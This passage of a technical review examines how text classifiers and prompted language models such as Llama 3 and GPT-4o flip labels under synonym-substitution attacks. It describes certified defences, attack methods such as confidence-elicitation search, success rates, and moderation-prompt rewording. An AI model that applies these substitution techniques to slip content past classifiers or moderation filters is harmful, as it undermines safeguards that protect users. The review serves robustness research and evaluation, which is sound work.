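*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5. The method uses a language model to rank the words of a text by importance and keeps only the most important ones. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing some words in each copy with substitutes from WordNet, an embedding and specialist word lists. A clustering program groups the copies by meaning, and only the predictions for the largest group count in the vote.

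If each copy keeps s of the n words, an attacker's change to one word is directly visible in s/n of the copies. For d changes, the share of copies with at least one visible change is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. If the copies keep 4 of 20 words, Δ is 20% for one change and 37% for two. The method certifies d changes if the lead in the vote is greater than 2γΔ. Here γ is the highest probability that a visible change alters the model's answer.

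| Average number of word changes certified | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, which leaves the hidden words blank | 1.24 | 2.78 |
| SelfDenoise, which has a language model fill them in | 1.38 | 3.08 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 |

SST-2 sentences have an average of 1.58 certified changes, with a standard deviation of also about 1.58. Many sentences therefore probably have none, so the average doesn't show that a typical sentence is safe against one change.

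The guarantee has two other weaknesses. It covers only the shortened text, but a swap in the original could change which words the language model keeps. The proof also assumes that two texts become identical once the changed word is hidden. This would be true if the replacement didn't depend on the hidden word, but a synonym lookup starts from that word, so "found" and "discovered" may receive different replacements.

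Nobody can measure γ for every possible change, so Wang and colleagues set it equal to the winning class's share of the vote. This assumes that the classifier's answer for a copy doesn't depend on whether the copy keeps the word under attack, which is least plausible for the words most likely to change the prediction. The approximation matters little when the vote is nearly unanimous, because γ is then close to its maximum of 1.

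### S-GBT

The defence that Bouri and colleagues published in June 2026, S-GBT, returns to small networks and makes their scores change more gradually. Earlier work by members of the same team, called GBM, penalised the network for steep slopes. S-GBT also penalises curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If Mⱼ is the steepest possible slope in input coordinate j, Tⱼₖ is the greatest possible curvature for coordinates j and k, and a substitution shifts the input by δ, their bound on the change in a score is

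Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

Flattening the scores should make swaps less harmful, but the second term doesn't tighten this bound. Mⱼ already limits the slope everywhere, so the first term is a valid bound by itself, and adding a positive number only loosens it. The curvature term would help if the first term used the actual slope at the original text, which may be much smaller than the maximum.

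Bouri and colleagues describe their results as certified robust accuracy, but they measured them by running three attacks. The figures are the percentage of texts whose predicted class those attacks failed to change, and other attacks might still change it. They cover only 1,000 texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so they are higher than accuracy over all texts would be. To correct for this, the table multiplies the results for PWWS, the WordNet attack, by the accuracy on unaltered text. Yahoo is a collection of questions and answers in ten topic classes.

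| Accuracy (%) | IMDB, convolutional | IMDB, recurrent | Yahoo, convolutional | Yahoo, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text, ordinary training | 89.7 | 89.1 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| Unaltered text, S-GBT | 79.4 | 88.4 | 63.3 | 66.4 |
| PWWS, S-GBT, as reported | 80.3 | 86.1 | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| PWWS, S-GBT, share of all texts | 63.8 | 76.1 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| PWWS, GBM, as reported | 76.3 | 76.8 | 66.2 | 67.0 |

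S-GBT is much more robust than ordinary training, which left at most 12.2% accuracy under PWWS, but it is unclear whether it improves on GBM. If the GBM figures are also shares of correctly classified texts, S-GBT is ahead in three of the four columns after conversion. If they are already shares of all texts, GBM is ahead in all four. The figures for earlier defences may be shares of all texts, since none exceeds the accuracy on unaltered text.

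The loss of accuracy on unaltered text varies a good deal between networks. On IMDB, the recurrent network lost less than one point, while the convolutional one lost more than ten. The curvature penalty also requires a network with smooth activation functions. Many convolutional networks are piecewise linear, so their curvature is zero almost everywhere and the penalty has no effect.

### Whether the classifier should ignore the difference

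All these methods protect against a chosen list of substitutes. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that this idea of robustness is too narrow for language. A classifier that is robust on "the movie was good" may classify "the film was nice" correctly but still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". If the list contains words with different meanings, robust training also teaches the classifier to ignore differences it needs.

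One proposed alternative is to test classifiers using linguistic rules. A rule such as negation turns a sentence into new ones whose correct labels are known and may differ from the original label. The classifier passes if its accuracy on the new sentences is at most slightly lower than usual.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested small networks on negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm, using sentences built from templates. IBP training gave no consistent benefit. It lowered the accuracy of fully connected networks on mixed sentiment from 47% to 29%, and raised that of convolutional networks on negation from 38% to 50%, which is chance level. BERT reached 79% on negation, although its accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences was about the same as that of the small networks.

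This is good evidence that IBP training doesn't teach a network to handle negation. It is weaker evidence that ignoring synonyms does harm, because the boxes in this experiment were tiny. The larger ones extended 0.01 from the original word along each of 50 dimensions, so their corners were only 0.07 away from it. The embedding was about 3.17 across, so such a box probably contained few or no other words.

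Ye and colleagues' results are more relevant to that concern. Their network lost little accuracy when the random replacements came from sets of up to 100 words, but it lost 21 points when the sets grew to 1,000. Making a network ignore distinctions between words can therefore greatly reduce its accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on which distinctions it has to ignore.

Jia and colleagues had already called this kind of robustness "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language. It doesn't cover negation or sarcasm, but a classifier that fails on those still has a separate fault worth fixing if its prediction changes when "discovered" replaces "found". However, robustness to a list of substitutes is necessary only if every substitute preserves the correct label. Jia and colleagues trained their networks without the language-model filter, so some of the prediction changes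 that this training removed may have been correct.

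## Whether large language models used as classifiers also flip

Most of the classifiers described so far learned a single task from thousands of labelled texts. A large language model can classify without that training. The user gives it an instruction and the text, and it continues with a label. A sentiment prompt in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) consists of the instruction "Classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG", followed by the review and the word "Label".

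A large language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the label words have probabilities as classes do in an ordinary classifier, with a margin between the top two. A test can replace a word in the review, such as "found" with "discovered", which can affect only that review's label, or a word in the instruction, such as "classify" with "categorise", which can affect the label of every review.

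The model may also answer with something that isn't a label. *Hatevolution* (2025), which measures how language models' hate-speech labels respond to changing vocabulary, counts such answers separately from flips. Its results also give a reason to distrust very low flip rates, since all but one of the models that never flipped had given every text the same label.

### Telling a flip from chance

Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the label can change even when the text doesn't. If a model in a two-class task labels a review correctly with probability q, two runs on that review disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% for q = 0.9.

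Searching for flips makes this worse, because a single wrong answer counts as a success. If a test runs the model once on each of M altered versions, and each run gives the right label with probability q, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − q^M. This is true even if the alterations have no effect. For q = 0.98 and ten synonyms, the chance is also about 18%.

Fixed decoding removes most of the random variation between runs. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), the locally run models always take the most probable token, so a changed decision should come from the changed text. The multiple-choice tests in *perturber* score each answer choice and take the highest, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer. When a model allows neither method, testers can run the original and the altered text many times. A label that appears in 19 of 20 runs before a swap and 4 of 20 afterwards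 has almost certainly flipped, while a drop from 19 to 17 could easily be chance.

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the model's written answers, not its probabilities. It prompts the model for 20 guesses at the label (six for yes-or-no questions) and for its confidence in them, from "Lowest" to "Highest", then combines the answers into a score for each class. The attack picks words at random, tries their counter-fitted neighbours, and keeps a replacement that lowers the score of the predicted class. To count as a success, the altered text must also have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.

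The table compares two temperatures, which set how randomly the model picks tokens. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning steps the questions don't state.

| Attack success rate, up to five words changed (%) | SST-2 | AG News | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, temperature near 0 | 19.7 | 30.7 | 45.7 |
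| Llama-3-8B, temperature 0.7 | 35.8 | 39.9 | 62.9 |
| Mistral-7B, temperature near 0 | 17.9 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B, temperature 0.7 | 25.6 | 78.4 | 58.4 |

Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased the success rate in all six cases and doubled it for Mistral on AG News. Some of the extra flips probably happened by chance. But another attack, SSPAttack, which changes many words and then undoes as many changes as it can, succeeded less often at 0.7 in four of the six cases.

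### One replaced word in Llama 3

Wang and colleagues, whose CluCERT method certifies some language-model predictions, give an example using a comment on an airline's response to delayed flights. Replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" changes the model's sentiment label. However, "polite" is weaker praise than "thoughtful", and one example doesn't show how often such changes happen.

Formento and colleagues report a rate for single-word replacements in a test of how the word limit affects their attack. The test used Llama-3-8B at a temperature near zero, with about 100 texts per dataset and up to ten synonyms per word. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals for samples of this size.

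| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | AG News | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 85 of 99 | 67 of 100 | 63 of 100 |
| Flipped by one word | 10 (11.8%) | 6 (9.0%) | 15 (23.8%) |
| Range for one word | 7–20% | 4–18% | 15–36% |
| Flipped by up to 5 words | 20.0% | 17.4% | 52.3% |
| Flipped by up to 10 words | 27.6% | 27.5% | 50.0% |
| Flipped by up to 20 words | 22.4% | 33.8% | 50.0% |

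So a prompted model does flip, but these numbers are less reliable than they look. On SST-2, raising the limit from 10 to 20 words lowered the success rate by five points. A larger limit could never lower the success rate of an exhaustive search, so the drop must come from the random choice of words or of tokens.

Llama 3's accuracy on the 100 unaltered AG News items also varied, from 67 to 71 correct across the five word limits. If the items were the same each time, at least four answers changed without any substitution, and only six flipped when one word was replaced. The SST-2 result is more reliable, because ten answers flipped while the number correct on the unaltered sentences varied by two.

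The search was far from thorough. Successful one-word attacks on AG News took 20 queries on average. Testing ten synonyms for a single word would take fewer, so the search seems to have moved on to another word when the first didn't work. But it didn't try every word in the text, and testing the same synonyms for every word would probably find more flips. The figures also can't be compared with TextFooler's one-word successes against BERT, because TextFooler tries up to 50 synonyms per word and starts with the most important words.

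StrategyQA probably has the highest rate because Llama 3's answers are often close to random guesses. If it answers some questions reliably and has even odds on the rest, an accuracy of 63% means that it answers 26% reliably and gets another 37% right by chance. More than half of its correct answers would then be due to chance, and a small change to the input could flip many of them.

The published examples raise the usual doubts about the substitutes. One AG News headline, which begins "Producer sues for Rings profits", is about a film producer claiming royalties from *The Lord of the Rings*. Changing "Producer" to "Producing" changed the prediction from world news to business. "Producing" is a related form, not a synonym, and "business" is arguably a better label than the official one.

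In another example, a reviewer called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the score for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33. This wasn't enough to flip the prediction, so a test that records only labels would miss the change. Replacing "look" with "heed" as well raised the score to 0.78.

### More candidates and a larger model

The number of candidate synonyms matters for Llama 3, as it does for smaller networks. With up to five words changed, raising the number of synonyms per word from 1 to 50 increased the success rate from 8% to 33% on SST-2, from 10% to 31% on AG News, and from 13% to 62% on StrategyQA.

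Formento and colleagues also attacked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With 20 synonyms per word, and presumably the same limit of five words, they flipped 14.6% of its correct answers on SST-2, 9.2% on AG News and 29.7% on StrategyQA. The rates for Llama 3 with 20 synonyms were 25.9%, 24.6% and 60.0%. The attack therefore flipped the larger model's correct answers about half as often, or less.

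A stronger search raised GPT-4o's rates to 28.4% on SST-2 and 14.8% on AG News. It used 50 synonyms per word, ranked the words by importance, and could change up to 10 words on SST-2 and 20 on AG News. Guo and colleagues' LBA attack changed a GPT-4o model's answer far more often, on 71.7% of MR snippets. The texts in MR and SST-2 are similar, so most of the difference probably comes from the attacks and their filters.

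### The same synonyms for old and new models

A fair comparison of large language models with BERT's relatives must use the same candidate replacements and the same search for every model. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) reports such a comparison. The attacks replaced words with WordNet synonyms in the same 1,000 texts per dataset and could change any number of words. The table gives the results for the standard search, which ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the classifier's confidence. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT, and the last four models are designed to generate text.

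| Attack success rate (%) | IMDB | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99 | 73 | 78 |
| DeBERTa | 70 | 78 | 91 |
| GPT-2 | 90 | 72 | 95 |
| GPT-Neo | 98 | 71 | 95 |
| T5 | 99 | 67 | 90 |
| Llama 3 | 98 | 67 | not reported |

Llama 3 was hardly more robust than the much smaller DistilBERT. No model was the most robust on every dataset. DeBERTa was the hardest to flip on IMDB but the easiest on AG News. These versions of Llama 3 were presumably fine-tuned, since they reached 96% accuracy on unaltered AG News items, compared with about 62% for the prompted model in Formento and colleagues' main test.

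These rates are for attacks that replaced many words. Successful attacks on Llama 3 replaced about 7% of the words in an IMDB review (roughly 15 words) and 28% in an AG News item (roughly 12). For DistilBERT on IMDB, limiting the attack to three words cut its success rate from 99% to 18%. The attacks could also use synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, and nobody checked the altered texts by hand. The comparison between models is still useful because all of them were tested with the same bad substitutes.

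### Which predictions change

Flips in newer models seem to cluster near the decision boundary. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tests models on slightly altered French inputs. It sorts the correct predictions by their original margin and divides them into four equal groups. For the three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), the group with the smallest margins contained between 83% and 96% of the harmful flips (from a correct answer to a wrong one), compared with the 25% expected if the margin made no difference. The edits weren't limited to synonyms, so this supports the boundary explanation for small changes in general.

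Only some flips are harmful, because a change can also correct a wrong answer, as in the *perturber* tests, or replace one wrong answer with another. Some flips in those tests came from a typing error or a doubled space. Swapping easily confused words could also flip an answer without changing the number of tokens, so extra tokens can't explain every flip.

### Replacing words in the instruction

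The instruction in a prompt applies to every text the model classifies, so rewording it can shift the whole boundary between two labels. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests this on content moderation, where a model decides whether to flag a text. It rewords the entire policy in the prompt, which is a much larger change than replacing one word with a synonym.

On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests worded to sound dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the acceptable texts with the original wording and 49% with the new one, so the label changed for at least 48% of them. The rate rose only from 21% to 24% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34% to 35% for Gemma-2-9B.

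How an instruction assigns its labels also affects predictions. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered Llama's false alarms even further, to 33%. On a benchmark of ethical judgements, the same swap raised the share of texts that Gemma wrongly let through from 6% to 46%, while rewording the policy left it at 6%. A synonym test on an instruction should therefore keep the order and names of the labels fixed. These tests didn't measure the effect of replacing just one word in the policy, which can't be inferred from results for a whole paraphrase.

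### Inside GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the effects of altered words through the layers of GPT-2, which a label alone can't show. The researchers replace 5%, 30% or 50% of the words in 300 Wikipedia passages with either WordNet synonyms or random words. They then measure how well a model predicts the text, how much its own continuation changes, and how far the activity in each layer shifts. The models don't classify the passages, so there are no labels to flip.

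The measure of prediction is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms raised this from 3.92 to 4.21 for GPT-2, so the typical probability fell by about a quarter. Replacing them with random words raised it to 4.67, so the probability fell by more than half. Part of the increase probably occurs because the new words are less expected than the old ones. GPT-2's continuation changed by 13% with synonyms and by 21% with random words.

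Synonyms had almost the same effect on prediction in the Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, as in the GPT-2 models. After each family's score on unaltered text was subtracted, the gap between the two families was only 0.02 at a replacement rate of 5% and 0.07 at 50%.

The results for individual layers are harder to interpret. A layer's activity before and after the change generally became less similar as more words changed. But the comparison matches tokens by position, and a synonym that takes an extra token shifts every token after it, so the measured difference combines the effect of the new word with the effect of the shift. The researchers also estimated how many independent directions the activity varies in, and found that synonyms changed this number comparatively little.

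For the same reason, they copied activity from the unaltered run into the altered one only when the change kept the number of tokens the same. Eshuijs and colleagues used this kind of copying to trace how an actor's name affects GPT-2's label. This work has no comparable trace for synonyms, so it can't show which parts of the network carry a synonym's effect to the output.

Chan and colleagues found that the choice of replacements matters as well as their number. In all six models, tokens that HotFlip chose to harm prediction did more damage than random tokens at the same positions. This matches the earlier results for RoBERTa, where the most damaging synonyms caused far more errors than random ones.

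### Medical articles

In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) also ran substitution tests on a specialised classifier, a fine-tuned model that assigns medical articles to 61 types, such as case reports and randomised trials. It uses SPECTER2, an encoder like BERT, rather than a prompted language model. An article's type depends on how the researchers did the study, so replacing the name of a disease or drug should not change the type.

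The team replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of the eligible terms, never just one. In one test it used synonyms, such as "large intestine cancer" for "colorectal cancer". In a harsher test it used a different concept of the same kind, such as an advanced bladder cancer. Performance fell as the share of replaced terms grew, and it fell further with new concepts than with synonyms. When 30% of the terms were replaced with synonyms, the original classifier and three versions trained to be more robust performed about equally.

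The hardest test replaced every eligible term with one for a different concept and disturbed the other words with random deletions, insertions and swaps. The classifier then lost 25.4% of the labels it had previously assigned correctly. Some of these losses came from garbled text, and the figure does not apply to synonym replacement. It also excludes labels that the changes corrected. With those included, the share of true labels that the classifier found fell from 65.8% to 51.3%, a relative drop of 22%.

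The errors suggest that the classifier relied on topic words. Ming and colleagues retrained it after replacing disease names and similar terms with category markers in half of the training articles, and added a penalty for representations that reveal the topic. The loss in the hardest test fell to 19.9%. Unlike many defences for sentiment classifiers, these changes didn't reduce performance on unaltered articles, perhaps because a disease name is less useful for recognising a study's design than an adjective is for recognising praise.

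### The newest models

Single-synonym flip rates are not available for the strongest models of late 2026. The one-word result above comes from an eight-billion-parameter model released in 2024, and the GPT-4o results come from tests that allowed several changes. Work from autumn 2026 covers newer models, but with other kinds of edits.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* offers the closest hint. It tests language models as judges that choose between two options or neither. Newer or larger models tended to be more stable. Colloquial fillers changed 12.0% of a Llama model's decisions, while each type of noise on its own changed only about 2% of a GPT model's. But typing errors and fillers usually leave the important words recognisable, whereas a synonym replaces the original word, so synonyms could flip more or fewer decisions.

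If a new model's rate were also about 2%, a test on 100 texts would find about two flips, too few to distinguish from chance. Estimating that rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 correctly classified texts. If the model's answers vary between runs, the test would also need repeated runs on the unaltered texts.
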